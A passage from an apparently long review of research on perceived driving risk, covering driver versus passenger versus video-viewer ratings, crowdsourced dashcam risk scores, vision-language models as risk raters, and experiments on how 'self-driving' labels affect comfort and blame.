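Starkey and Charlton think control is an important part of the answer. People tend to believe that things will turn out better when they are in charge, which psychologists call the illusion of control. Starkey and Charlton describe a 1999 experiment by Horswill and McKenna in which everyone watched the same video, but half imagined being the driver and half imagined being a passenger. The imaginary drivers chose speeds 10 km/h higher than in the footage, and the imaginary passengers 6 km/h higher. Because the footage was identical, the difference must come from the role, though it was a difference in preferred speed, not perceived risk.

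A driver's sense of control is sometimes justified, because a driver who feels uneasy can slow down and make the road safer before she rates it. Starkey and Charlton consider this likely, but they did not record how fast people drove at the 13 places. If slowing down were the main cause, the gap between the groups should have been widest on bends, where drivers have the most reason to slow down, but the groups agreed there.

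The explanation based on spare attention has a similar problem. Someone who is busy driving has less attention left for judging risk than a viewer does. Bends take more attention to drive than straight roads, so this explanation also predicts the widest gap between drivers' and viewers' ratings on bends. Starkey and Charlton suggest that difficult driving also feels risky in itself, which would have raised the drivers' ratings there. That may be right, but a theory with two opposite effects could fit almost any pattern.

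To explain their ratings, viewers named 39.7 features each on average, such as a bend or poor visibility, compared with 21.5 for drivers and 22.9 for passengers. The viewers may have listed more because they had only the picture to go on, whereas the others could remember how the road had felt. Being busy driving probably doesn't explain the difference, because passengers, who only had to look, named barely more features than drivers, and everyone gave their reasons in the laboratory while watching video. Only viewers mentioned the car's position in its lane.

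The passengers also help to separate the effect of control from the effect of being in the car. Starkey and Charlton describe them as having partial control because they could speak to the driver, but they couldn't brake. They still relaxed on the open stretches. Sitting in a car that is moving smoothly along a clear road seems to be calming even for someone who isn't driving. The viewers felt no motion, and they watched a screen 93 cm wide from 2.3 metres away, which filled only about 23 degrees of their field of view.

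The viewers may also have been warier because they saw one short clip after another and assumed that each contained something to worry about. People in the car travelled for more than two hours and rated 13 moments, so most of what they experienced was uneventful road. Starkey and Charlton acknowledge that the sessions differed greatly in length, and propose a shorter route so that viewers can watch all of it.

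There were only ten passengers, so all of this is uncertain. Most plausibly, lack of control raises perceived risk in general, while being in the car makes uneventful stretches feel calm.

### Riding in an automated car

Passengers in the New Zealand study had a human driver, whose habits are fairly easy to predict. In *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles*, Bhide, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) argue that passengers in an automated car may perceive more risk than someone driving, partly because they may not understand what the car is doing or about to do.

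In *Passengers' acceptance and perceptions of risk while riding in an automated vehicle*, Pascale, Rodwell and colleagues (2021) took 60 people aged 21 to 82 for a ten-minute ride on public roads in Queensland, Australia. They classed the car as Level 3, but the participants sat in the front passenger seat or in the back, so none had to respond to a takeover request. Before and after the ride, the participants rated the riskiness of manoeuvres such as turning, accelerating and braking on the approach to an intersection.

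Risk ratings fell after the ride, and acceptance of the car rose by a smaller amount. Most people had presumably only imagined the car when they gave the earlier ratings, so the change shows that the ride calmed them, but not which set of ratings was closer to the actual hazard.

Pascale and colleagues had expected people in the front seat to perceive more risk than those in the back, because they had the driver's view but not the controls. They found differences between seats, but no clear pattern. Their strangest finding was that passengers perceived less risk on rides with more false hazards, which are obstacles the car detects when nothing is there. Passengers may have taken the car's reactions as a sign of caution, or rides with many false hazards may have differed in other ways, such as the traffic. If people do find false hazards reassuring, that is a worry for supervision, because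 a car that reacts to nothing is making an error.

*Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Safety (CHAD) Study* (Rakotonirainy, Glaser and colleagues, 2023), by a team with several of the same members, later put 73 people in the driver's seat for 30 minutes on a closed test track. The car sometimes asked them to take over. Perceived risk fell again, whether the car made many requests or few. The researchers infer that people had overestimated the risk beforehand, but half an hour on a track with an expert on board can't establish that either.

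They also found that people who had held a licence for longer gave lower risk ratings. In the New Zealand comparison, the drivers were the most experienced group and gave the lowest ratings, so experience could explain some of the gap that Starkey and Charlton attribute to control. However, Charlton and colleagues found no significant effect of age on the ratings of their 69 simulator participants.

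### Where a supervising driver fits

A Level 2 driver shares some of a driver's situation and some of an observer's.

| | Driver | Supervising driver | Passenger | Video viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the speed and path | Yes | Partly, through settings and by overriding | No | No |
| Can brake or steer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Feels the car move | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knows what the car will do next | Usually | Not always | Not always | Not always |

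A driver supervising an automated car should feel safer than a passenger, because they can brake, but less safe than someone driving, because they don't know whether the car is about to brake. If the New Zealand results carry over, supervising drivers will also relax on open roads in a way that video viewers do not. Ratings of clips would then overstate the risk they feel during quiet driving, when their attention is most likely to slip.

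Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, compared supervising the automation with manual driving. Thirty people drove a Toyota Corolla on Dutch roads, partly by hand and partly with the car controlling its speed and helping to steer. They squeezed a small sensor under the thumb whenever they perceived risk. The risk they reported did not differ significantly between the two modes. They trusted the situation slightly less with the automation on (83.7%) than when driving by hand (85.4%).

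So these supervising drivers were close to ordinary drivers, but half of them said they had sometimes forgotten to squeeze the sensor, so the study could have missed a difference. The Corolla also needs continual help from the driver to stay in its lane. People overruled its steering about three times a minute and kept a foot on or above the pedals for 66% of the time that it was controlling the speed. In a car that needs less help, a supervising driver might feel more like a passenger.

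The automation did reduce the actual hazard on quiet motorways, cutting the number of times the car came within 0.8 seconds of the vehicle ahead from 81 an hour to 11. The drivers did not report less risk as a result. They had reported risk at only about 3% of such moments. Like the power poles, following too closely becomes dangerous only if something else goes wrong, and there is little to notice until then.

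Drivers kept their feet near the pedals less on the busy motorway than on the quiet one, although the busy one had more merging traffic. Stapel and colleagues point out that the quiet stretch always came first, so the drivers may have come to rely on the car more, or may just have wanted to sit more comfortably.

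## Dashcam scenes rated by large online crowds

The New Zealand comparison of drivers, passengers and viewers had only 10 to 14 people in each group, so one unusual person could noticeably shift a group's average. Online, researchers can collect ratings from hundreds of people for a few hundred dollars. In *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision* (2023), de Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues used 210 photographs taken from a car on ordinary drives around Karlsruhe, Germany. A third showed city streets, a third residential streets, and a third rural roads and motorways.

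Each person saw 100 of the photographs, chosen at random, and used a slider to rate how risky each situation would be for a driver, from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). The researchers multiplied the ratings by ten. They discarded 540 of the 1,918 responses, mostly repeat entries from the same internet address, which left 1,378 people and about 650 ratings per photograph.

The researchers preferred photographs to video because a video also shows how the driver responds. If the driver brakes for a busy junction, one viewer may rate the scene as risky because the junction is busy, while another may rate it as safe because the driver braked. But a photograph doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

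### How averaging turns noisy ratings into a stable score

To test whether the averages were stable, de Winter and colleagues split the participants into two halves of 689 and averaged each photograph's ratings within each half. The correlation between the two sets of averages, called the split-half reliability, was 0.98, so a second crowd recruited in the same way would rank the photographs in almost the same order.

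Individuals agreed with the crowd much less. On average, one person's ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the crowd's average ratings of the same photographs. The correlation was about zero or negative for one person in 20, and 0.69 or more for another one in 20.

These two results are compatible. The photographs' average ratings have a standard deviation of 8.1 points out of 100. If each rating is the photograph's true average plus a random error, a correlation of 0.41 implies that the errors have a standard deviation of about 18 points, because 8.1² ÷ (8.1² + 18²) = 0.17, which is 0.41 squared. One person's error is thus more than twice as large as the typical difference between photographs. Averaging over n people divides the error by √n.

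| People averaged | Typical error (points) | Expected correlation between two such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.91 |
| 326 | 1 | 0.985 |

In the split-half test, each half supplied about 326 ratings per photograph, so the observed 0.98 is almost exactly what this simple model predicts. The table also shows that averages from only a few raters are unreliable. Xiang and colleagues averaged about five people per clip. If their viewers' ratings were as noisy as these, clip averages from five new viewers would have correlated only 0.50 with the originals.

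Some of the "error" comes from consistent differences between people rather than carelessness. One person may always worry about lorries and another about cyclists, and averaging removes these differences along with the careless mistakes. Researchers would have to ask the same people to rate the same photographs twice to separate the two, which de Winter and colleagues did not do. They suggest that an automated car could estimate how risky a typical driver finds a scene and slow down accordingly. That might suit drivers on average, but the estimate could be well off for the person in the car.

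### What made a photograph look risky

De Winter and colleagues then tried to predict the crowd's averages with YOLOv4, an object detector from 2020 that draws a box around each person or vehicle it finds. They used two measures, the number of people in the photograph and the average size of the boxes around road users, since a nearby car fills a larger box. Together these predicted the crowd's averages with a correlation of 0.62. Adding the speed of the car that took the photograph raised it to 0.75, which accounts for 56% of the variation between photographs. The formula was:

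predicted rating = 34.9 + 2.32 × people + 0.05 × box size − 0.70 × speed

Box size is the average square root of the boxes' areas in pixels, and speed is in metres per second. The prediction is about 43 for a street with three people, a box size of 100 and a speed of 5 metres per second, and about 21 for an empty road at 20 metres per second.

The formula matched the crowd's average ratings better than 98.6% of the individual raters did. This comparison favours the formula, because de Winter and colleagues fitted it to those averages, while the raters gave only their own opinions. They also fitted and tested it on the same photographs, some taken less than three seconds apart on the same drive, so it may do worse on other roads. Its largest underestimate was for a railway crossing whose tracks the detector could not recognise, which the crowd rated 49.7 and the formula predicted at 30.4.

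The minus sign in front of speed means that higher speeds predicted lower risk ratings, even though driving faster on a given road makes it more dangerous. The raters couldn't see the speed, but it helped to predict their ratings because the driver had chosen it to suit the road, going fast where the road was straight and clear and slowing down for bends and pedestrians. The photograph with the lowest rating showed a completely straight, empty road.

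Still photographs probably exaggerate this pattern. The highest-rated photograph showed an oncoming car close ahead, but the camera car was almost stationary, which a video would have made obvious. But de Winter and colleagues cite video studies with correlations between −0.45 and −0.63, so the missing speed information is not the whole explanation.

The formula would be misleading inside a car. If an automated car sped up from 10 to 20 metres per second on the same street, the predicted rating would fall by 7 points, even though a crash would involve four times the energy. The formula describes how people feel about roads where cars usually go that fast, which is a poor guide to how they would feel if the car accelerated. On an orderly, high-speed road, a supervising driver may also feel little risk even though a mistake by the automation could have severe consequences.

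### Hazards that people are used to

American raters gave the German photographs an average rating of 37.8, compared with 27.0 for Russians and 24.2 for Ukrainians. The groups differed less in how they ordered the photographs. The average ratings of the American group and the combined Russian and Ukrainian group correlated at 0.82, compared with about 0.86 expected for two random groups of those sizes. How often people drove mattered even less, as the average ratings of those who drove at least monthly and those who drove less correlated at 0.96.

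In *Risk perception*, Bazilinskyy, Eisma and colleagues (2020) showed 800 people 16 one-minute dashcam videos, four each from India, Venezuela, the United States and Western Europe. The videos showed normal driving in good weather, and the researchers did not select them for incidents. Participants pressed a key whenever they felt the situation becoming risky, even slightly.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues wanted to compare two possible effects of familiarity, which they call desensitisation and expertise. People might stop noticing or minding hazards that are common where they live, or local experience might make them better at spotting those hazards.

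The clearest sign of desensitisation came from a video of an Indian highway. When the car approached a vehicle stopped on the road, participants from India were less likely to press the key than those from the United States, Venezuela or the rest of the world. The car was also straddling two lanes then, so either hazard could explain the difference. Indian participants also responded less to motorcycles and other two-wheelers, including some in the American and Venezuelan videos. Venezuelans responded less to pedestrians standing at the edge of a Venezuelan street.

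At other moments, participants' reactions seemed to reflect their expertise in local traffic. Venezuelans more often reacted to some inconspicuous roadworks in a Venezuelan city, Americans to parked cars on American streets, and Western Europeans to cyclists and pedestrians on their own busy streets. In one video, Indian participants were relatively untroubled when the car overtook on the right, which is normal in India, but more concerned than Western Europeans when it overtook on the left. A general reluctance to press the key can't explain this difference.

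There are several reasons to be cautious about the individual examples:

- The groups were small, with 52 people from India, 75 from Venezuela, 79 from the United States and 32 from Western Europe.
- The researchers compared five groups in every five-second stretch of 16 videos, which comes to 1,920 pairwise comparisons. Even with their strict threshold (p < .005), about ten could have passed by chance.
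- Either a lower or a higher response to local hazards would have supported one of the two hypotheses, and the researchers did not predict beforehand which hazards would produce which.

Overall, the Americans pressed the key more than most other groups. They were also older, and only 28% of them were men, compared with 65% to 73% of the other groups. Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge that age and gender could explain the difference, or that the Americans may have taken the task more seriously.

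Two findings also count against a general numbness to danger. Indian participants, like everyone else, found the Indian videos riskiest overall. In the study by de Winter and colleagues, Indian raters gave the German photographs an average of 34.5, slightly above the average for the whole crowd. If people do get used to danger, they seem to get used only to particular hazards.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues also describe a 2019 comparison by Ventsislavova and others in which Chinese drivers responded to 70% of hazards, Spanish drivers to 80% and British drivers to 85%. All three groups did equally well when the video stopped and they had to predict what would happen next. This suggests that they differed in what they considered worth reporting, and the same may be true of the groups in the four-region study. In another study that Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe, drivers detected more hazards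 in videos from their own country, which fits a difference in expertise better than a difference in what they considered worth reporting.

A driver who expects stopped cars on the highway may be right to feel calm, because she is ready to steer around them. But that readiness helps less if she is supervising an automated car that has not detected one. She may see the stopped car in time and still not intervene, because in her experience it isn't a reason for alarm.

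### Why a reliable rating can be wrong

Neither study compared its ratings with crash records, so we can't tell from the reliability of 0.98 whether the riskiest-looking photographs showed the most dangerous places. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share. If nearly everyone overlooks roadside power poles, as people did in the New Zealand simulator, adding more raters will not make the average rating reflect the danger of the poles.

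Reliability limits accuracy because a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, except by chance. For the crowd's averages, the limit is √0.98, or 0.99, so their correlation with crash risk could be anywhere from zero to almost perfect. For a single rater, the limit is about 0.41, so one person's answers are a poor test of whether people can judge danger.

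Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that their participants found Indian roads the riskiest, in line with road-death statistics. This match is encouraging, but it is a weak test because there were only four videos from each region. Researchers could test this better by photographing many stretches of road with known crash and traffic counts and checking whether the crowd's average risk ratings predict crashes per vehicle.

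### AI models as raters

If a computer program could reproduce the crowd's ratings, researchers could score far more scenes than people have time to watch. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can use context that a detector like YOLOv4 misses. In *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024) gave the same 210 photographs to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. Given one photograph at a time, it answered "20" out of 100 in 74% of cases, and its average ratings correlated only 0.38 with the crowd's.

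The model did much better when it could compare four photographs at once. Combining its repeated answers to 24 differently worded questions raised the correlation to 0.78, and adding the detector's two measures and the car's speed raised it to 0.83. Some questions about stress, comfort and confidence matched the crowd's risk ratings slightly better than a direct question about risk. Driessen and colleagues take this as a hint that people who rate "risk" are partly judging how comfortable or difficult the driving would be.

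That model is now old, and it was given only photographs. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) tested six recent models on real video, mostly dashcam footage of accidents. At each of several moments, the models received 31 frames covering the previous five seconds, then decided whether to issue a warning and rated the risk from 0 (none) to 4 (critical). Three people did the same with identical frames from 180 of the clips. Unlike a supervising driver, they could pause and replay the frames.

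In clips with a hazard, people warned 25% of the time one second before the labelled start of the hazard and 84% of the time half a second before the accident. They also warned on 13% of the excerpts from hazard-free clips. This false-alarm rate, which Xiang's study lacked, gives a d′ of about 2.1 when combined with the 84% hit rate.

Vasileva also checked whether each rater gave a higher risk rating just after the hazard began than just before. With ties counted as half, individual raters scored 0.73 on average, where 0.5 would mean they could not tell the two moments apart. Averaging the three raters' ratings raised the score to 0.82. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon came closest to the individual raters, scoring 0.06 lower, while the other four models scored 0.14 to 0.18 lower.

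The models erred in opposite directions. One second before the hazard began, Claude Opus 5.5 issued warnings on 57% of the clips, more than twice as often as people. Half a second before the accident, Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL still issued them on only 19%. Averaging repeated answers from the same model would not correct this kind of error. Opus 5.5 answered fairly consistently when Vasileva repeated the question, so averaging its answers would still produce too many warnings before the hazard.

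To find out what the models were reacting to, Vasileva used a video editor to erase the road user who caused the accident. In a checked sample of 81 successful edits, the warning rate half a second before impact fell by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model, so the hazard itself prompted many of the warnings. But Opus 5.5 still warned on 25 of the 81 edited clips, compared with 6 for a person who did not know what had been removed. Four of those six warnings were about the path of the camera car, which still swerved to avoid the erased road user.

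Older models had particular trouble with motion. Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, asked more than 25 of these models and eight people basic questions about sequences of driving images. The best model got 57% right, and the people got between 54% and 65%. Models were good at noticing traffic lights but poor at telling whether the car was turning or accelerating. The answers weren't risk ratings, but a rater who misses acceleration will probably misjudge some risks.

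Severity is another weakness, at least for small models. In *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues tested three of them on 500 images of roads in Bangladesh. The models were right about whether a hazard was present 88% to 89% of the time, but always answering "yes" would have scored 89%. One recognised none of the 58 hazards the researchers labelled highly severe. Another named rickshaws as the main hazard in 426 images, when the correct number was 205. The study had no images from other countries, so it can't show that unfamiliar traffic caused these errors. Only one person initially labelled each image, and the researchers didn't measure how well people would agree on severity.

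Models may also be poor substitutes for particular groups of people. Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, tested this with short Instagram videos unrelated to driving. They asked two models to predict, from the profiles of 673 people, how stimulating each person had found the videos. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' basic predictions scored 0.14 against the real answers, while people's ratings scored 0.29 against each other's. Both models predicted a difference between younger and older people that did not exist, and understated a real one between men and women. A researcher who asked such a model to answer as an Indian motorcyclist might likewise find a national difference that does not exist, or miss a real one.

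## The same crossing labelled self-driving or human-driven

An automated car may seem risky because of how it moves, or simply because a computer is driving it. Researchers can separate these two explanations by showing people the same driving and changing only whether it is labelled self-driving or human-driven.

In *Autonomy bias*, by Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024), 1,133 people in British Columbia rated eight short videos of cars meeting pedestrians at crossings. The cars presumably all had human drivers, but the researchers told each person that the cars in four of the videos, chosen at random, were driving themselves. On average, people rated the encounters slightly worse when they believed a computer was driving. The researchers also concluded that this bias varies widely from person to person, but their data support that much less well than they support the average effect.

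### Eight clips and two labels

The team took the clips from footage it had filmed in 2018 at Vancouver crossings without traffic lights. From 3,176 close encounters, it picked 36 that involved dark, recent saloon cars, because these could pass for self-driving ones, and then chose eight. The passing time (the gap between one road user leaving the crossing point and the next reaching it) was under 2 seconds in three clips, 2 to 3 seconds in three, and 3 to 4 seconds in two.

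The team advertised the survey on Facebook and Instagram without mentioning self-driving cars, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions about them. Participants read that a self-driving vehicle carries out all driving tasks, including yielding at crossings. They then watched four clips labelled as showing a self-driving car and four labelled as showing a regular car. Each clip carried the self-driving label for about half the participants and the regular-car label for the rest.

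After each clip, people rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from −10 to 10. One statement was that the pedestrian felt comfortable. Another was that the pedestrian's risk of injury was low, and this rating is the closest to a measure of perceived risk. Ratings of two more statements, on whether the car had yielded and whether it should have, gave a score for yielding.

The experiment only works if people believe the labels. Before revealing the deception, the researchers asked whether the two kinds of car had behaved differently, and only eight people's comments showed that they had realised the labels were false. When asked directly afterwards, 102 people said they had not believed the labels. But 60 of them had just described differences between the "self-driving" and regular cars, so the researchers concluded that they had believed the labels after all. They excluded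 the other 42 and analysed data from 1,091 people. This is fairly convincing, although another 347 people had left the survey without giving final consent, and some of them may have been suspicious.

### From rating points to seconds

Gill and colleagues modelled each rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = effect of the clip + the person's usual level + the person's shift for "self-driving" clips

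The researchers call the shift in a person's ratings when clips are labelled "self-driving" autonomy bias. It is negative if the person rates those clips worse than they would have without that label. Someone who rates every crossing as dangerous, whatever its label, has a low usual rating but no autonomy bias.

Ratings differed between clips partly because of passing time, the time by which the car and the pedestrian missed each other. People gave better ratings when it was longer, so the researchers could express the label's effect in seconds. For yielding, the label lowered the average rating by 0.35 points, and each extra second of passing time raised it by 1.40 points. The label therefore lowered the rating as much as shortening the passing time by 0.35 ÷ 1.40 = 0.25 seconds.

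| Rating | Average effect of the label (points) | Effect of one more second (points) | Label effect in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | −0.35 | 1.40 | −0.25 |
| Safety | −0.20 | 1.75 | −0.11 |
| Comfort | −0.45 | 1.12 | −0.40 |

All three average effects were statistically significant but small on a scale that spans 20 points. The effect on safety, the rating closest to perceived risk, was the smallest. In an earlier study at the same crossings, the team found that a car must leave pedestrians 1.2 seconds more than a bicycle must for them to seem equally comfortable, which is three times the label's effect on comfort.

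The figures in points are more trustworthy than those in seconds. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but each clip had a fixed passing time. The clips also differed in other ways, such as the car's speed, and with only eight clips it is hard to tell how much of the difference in ratings was due to passing time. If an extra second really changed ratings by half as many points, every figure in the last column would double.

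### How much people really differ

Individual judgements varied widely around the averages. By the comfort ratings, 41% of people judged the "self-driving" cars more harshly by the equivalent of at least one second, 34% judged them more kindly by at least that much, and 25% fell in between. A self-driving car would have to leave 3.7 seconds more than a human driver for 85% of people to feel that pedestrians were as comfortable with it. Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2023) had already recommended that margin in *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles*, a report for the Vancouver region's transport authority. The margin is large, since a car at 30 km/h covers 31 metres in 3.7 seconds.

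But each person's shift is estimated from just four ratings with each label, so someone who happened to be in a generous mood during the "self-driving" clips would seem more comfortable with self-driving cars than they really were. The individual shifts in comfort had a standard deviation of 3.84 points, while their average standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically is from the true value, was 3.16 points. This rough comparison suggests that most of the spread could be noise.

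An error of 3.16 points is equivalent to 3.16 ÷ 1.12 = 2.8 seconds, so even if everybody had the same bias of −0.40 seconds, the estimates of each person's bias would vary widely. If the errors followed a normal curve, 42% of people would appear at least a second harsher on self-driving cars, 31% at least a second kinder, and 27% in between. These percentages are almost the same as the 41%, 34% and 25% that the researchers reported.

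People do seem to differ somewhat. The shift in comfort was individually significant for 13.5% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Because independent variances add up, subtracting the noise gives an estimate of the real spread:

√(3.84² − 3.16²) = 2.2 points

This is 57% of the apparent spread. The 3.7-second margin is 3.3 seconds above the average of 0.4, and 57% of 3.3 is 1.9, so the margin needed for 85% of people falls to about 2.3 seconds. On the same assumptions, about 38% of people would be at least a second harsher, 24% at least a second kinder, and 38% in between.

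Gill and colleagues acknowledge that they had little statistical power to detect any one person's bias, which is partly why they grouped people by a one-second threshold instead of by significance. But the threshold does not reduce the noise in each person's estimate. Even the 2.3-second figure may be unreliable, because it assumes that each additional second of passing time adds equally to comfort. No clip had a passing time above 4 seconds, and once a gap is long enough, lengthening it probably makes little difference.

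People's stated enthusiasm or anxiety about self-driving cars had a correlation of only 0.1 with their bias in the ratings, and the researchers infer that the two attitudes are distinct. Men, for example, were more enthusiastic than other participants but rated the "self-driving" clips more harshly, perhaps because they expected more of the technology. Noisy measurements weaken correlations, however, and only about a third of the variance in the comfort shifts appears to be real. The underlying correlation might therefore be nearer 0.1 ÷ √0.32, or 0.18, which is still low enough to make the researchers' interpretation plausible.

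### Whose comfort the viewers were judging

Viewers watched from outside the car as a stranger crossed the road, so to rate comfort they had to guess how the pedestrian felt. A viewer who thought the car was perfectly safe might still have rated comfort low, expecting the pedestrian to be nervous of it. That could be why the label affected comfort ratings more than safety ratings.

These ratings are therefore weak evidence of how much risk a supervising driver perceives, because that driver sits inside the car and can brake. The label also described a car that does all the driving, whereas a Level 2 car needs a person to watch the road. Telling viewers that someone was supervising might have reduced the effect, or increased it if they doubted that the person was paying attention.

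Pedestrians who judge the risk for themselves may respond differently from people who only watch. Gill and colleagues describe two earlier deception experiments in which people's willingness to cross did not depend significantly on whether the car seemed automated, although most participants in one experiment said they felt less safe. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025) reports a questionnaire in which people said that, as pedestrians, they would be more cautious around automated cars in most of the situations described. The researchers suggest that in the exception, people trusted an automated car to follow the traffic rules.

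The report for the transport authority recommends that self-driving cars identify themselves to other road users, and a large majority of participants wanted this. A visible sign could help pedestrians know what to expect. But if the experiment is right, the sign would also make the average crossing seem slightly less comfortable, even if the car drove exactly as a person would.

### Blame for identical mishaps

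The label also matters after something goes wrong. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues at Cardiff University gave 206 people in Britain six illustrated stories in which the participant was a passenger in a car (*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, 2024). In one, a child runs out from between parked cars and the car swerves. Each story had three endings: a near miss, a collision without injuries, and a collision with injuries. Half the participants read that an experienced human was driving, and half that an advanced computer system was. Both drivers had "an impeccable safety record".

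In five of the six stories, people blamed the computer more than the human for the same events. The extra blame appeared only after a collision, not after a near miss. People also trusted the computer less than the human to drive safely in future, which is closer to a judgement of risk than blame is. But they knew how the story ended when they gave all these answers, as did the viewers who rated responsibility in Xiang's full clips.

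The exception was a story in which pedestrians step out from in front of a stopped bus, where people blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues proposed that people expect computers to react faster than humans, but expect humans to read a situation better. By this explanation, people would blame a human more for not anticipating that bus passengers may cross the road, and a computer more when a child appears without warning and only a fast reaction can help.

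The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the result, so they tested it on 200 new people. They wrote two versions of each of four stories, one with strong clues to what was coming and one with weak clues. In one story, a pedestrian at the kerb either faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, or faces away and steps backwards into it. As predicted, people blamed the computer more when the clues were weak and the human more when they were strong. The evidence for this reversal is modest (p = .032), but it counts against the idea that people always hold computers to a higher standard.

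If supervising drivers share these expectations, they may rely on the car in sudden emergencies and be more willing to step in when a person could foresee the danger. The experiments did not test this, because the passengers in the stories could not intervene.

The Cardiff group has since run three more experiments that vary the driver label, with 129, 152 and 171 people. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (*Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, 2026) wrote nine stories in which a car meets an obstacle such as a deer, a cyclist or a stationary tow truck. In the first experiment, the car crosses a broken white line to get round the obstacle, which is legal in Britain if it is safe. People blamed the computer more than a professional human driver in emergencies, but not when there was time to think. This result roughly fits the earlier explanation.

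In the second experiment, the line was solid and crossing it was illegal. People now blamed the computer more than the human, by an average of 4.54 out of 10 to 3.86, whether or not there was an emergency. The researchers thought that people might see computers as rule-followers and find it harder to excuse them for breaking a rule. If so, a computer that stayed in its lane should have got less blame than a human who did the same, but in the third experiment it got more.

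Blame depended far more on how the story ended than on who was driving. In the second experiment, a collision raised average blame by 2.6 points compared with a near miss, while labelling the driver a computer raised it by 0.7. The label had a larger effect on trust, which was about two points lower for the computer in all three experiments. Much of that distrust probably existed already. In the first experiment, the computer group rated their trust in self-driving technology at 3.8 out of 10 before reading the stories. Afterwards they gave the computer in the stories 5.2, and the other group gave the human driver 7.3.

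In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a new crash story and also found that people blamed a machine more than a human. Two OpenAI language models from 2023 showed the same bias, so a researcher who uses such models to rate driving could reproduce it. They also reanalysed an experiment by Liu and Du, in which 325 people in China read a news report of a fatal crash in a car that shared the driving with a human. Average blame was 7.92 out of 10 when the automation had caused the crash and 7.42 when the human had. However, the question about the automation also named its manufacturer, so some of the extra blame may have been for the company.

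People readily blame the company when a self-driving car is in a collision. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) told 2,647 people about a collision between another car and either a self-driving car or a taxi with a human driver. On a blame scale from 0 to 100, people gave the self-driving car's company an average of 68 and the taxi driver's company an average of 35.

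The car and the taxi driver themselves got more similar ratings. Given a deliberately vague description, people blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver, at 64.0 against 59.8. Average blame no longer differed once they learned five more facts, including whether the car or driver could have foreseen the crash and had tried to prevent it. Some of these facts were strange for a machine, such as whether it had wanted to crash, so the result may not apply to ordinary accidents. But it suggests that people rely on the label mainly when they know little else about the crash.

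## How perceived risk rises and falls within a single event

A supervising driver has to decide in the moment whether to brake, so it matters when the sense of danger begins, how long it lasts and how quickly it fades. Continuous ratings show these changes, which a single rating of a whole clip does not, but they require special equipment, so such studies tend to be small.

In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected discrete ratings of clips from 2,164 people online, then used them to calculate how perceived risk probably rose and fell during each event.

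### The events and the ratings

The researchers simulated 105 motorway events as seen from an automated car. There were four types:

- The car ahead braked hard.
- A vehicle merged in front from a slip road, then braked hard.
- A vehicle in the next lane moved towards the automated car, sometimes hesitating or turning back.
- The automated car itself merged into dense traffic.

In most events, the starting gap was 5, 15 or 25 metres and the cruising speed was 80, 100 or 120 km/h. The 5-metre gap is extreme, since a car at 100 km/h covers it in 0.18 seconds.

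The researchers cut each 30- or 36-second event into six-second clips. Each viewer watched 16 events and, after every clip, rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10.

That makes 84 ratings per person, or about 182,000 in total, of which He and colleagues kept 141,628. They discarded a viewer's ratings of an event if they correlated below 0.3 with the group's average pattern for that event, which seems to have removed about 22% of the data. This rule should catch people who weren't paying attention, but it can also remove attentive viewers, including those who felt the danger peak at a different time. Individuals often agree only loosely with the group, as in the photograph study by de Winter and colleagues. The remaining ratings probably agreed with each other more than the full set did.

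### From clip ratings to a curve

The method assumes that each rating is the peak of perceived risk during the clip. Many different curves could have the same peaks, so the researchers restricted the shape. They modelled perceived risk as a baseline plus a pulse for each important moment in the script, such as when another vehicle appears, changes lane or brakes. They took the start time of each pulse from the script and estimated its height from the ratings.

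A pulse rises quickly and fades slowly. Its basic formula is:

pulse = t^(α − 1) × e^(−t/β), scaled so that its highest point is 1

Here t is the number of seconds since the manoeuvre began, while α and β control how fast the pulse rises and fades. He and colleagues estimated α and β from an earlier experiment in which 25 people supervised a simulated Level 2 car and pressed a sensor harder when they felt more at risk.

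If α is 3 and β is 1 second, for example, the pulse peaks 2 seconds after the car ahead brakes. It falls to 54% of its peak by 4 seconds and to 16% by 6 seconds.

Suppose the car ahead brakes 7 seconds into an event, and a viewer rates the second clip (seconds 6 to 12) at 6. With a baseline of 1, the pulse must be 5 points high. The third clip starts 5 seconds after the braking, when the pulse is at 31% of its peak, so the curve predicts a rating of 1 + 5 × 0.31 = 2.6. If the viewer gave the third clip a 4, the program makes the pulse fade more slowly, and it keeps adjusting until the curve roughly fits all the ratings. When pulses overlap, the program usually follows the higher one, because adding them could create unrealistic peaks.

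### Brief peaks and sustained risk

Two clips can get the same rating even though one was frightening for a second and the other was uncomfortable throughout. Here are two invented clips, with perceived risk in each second:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief peak | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
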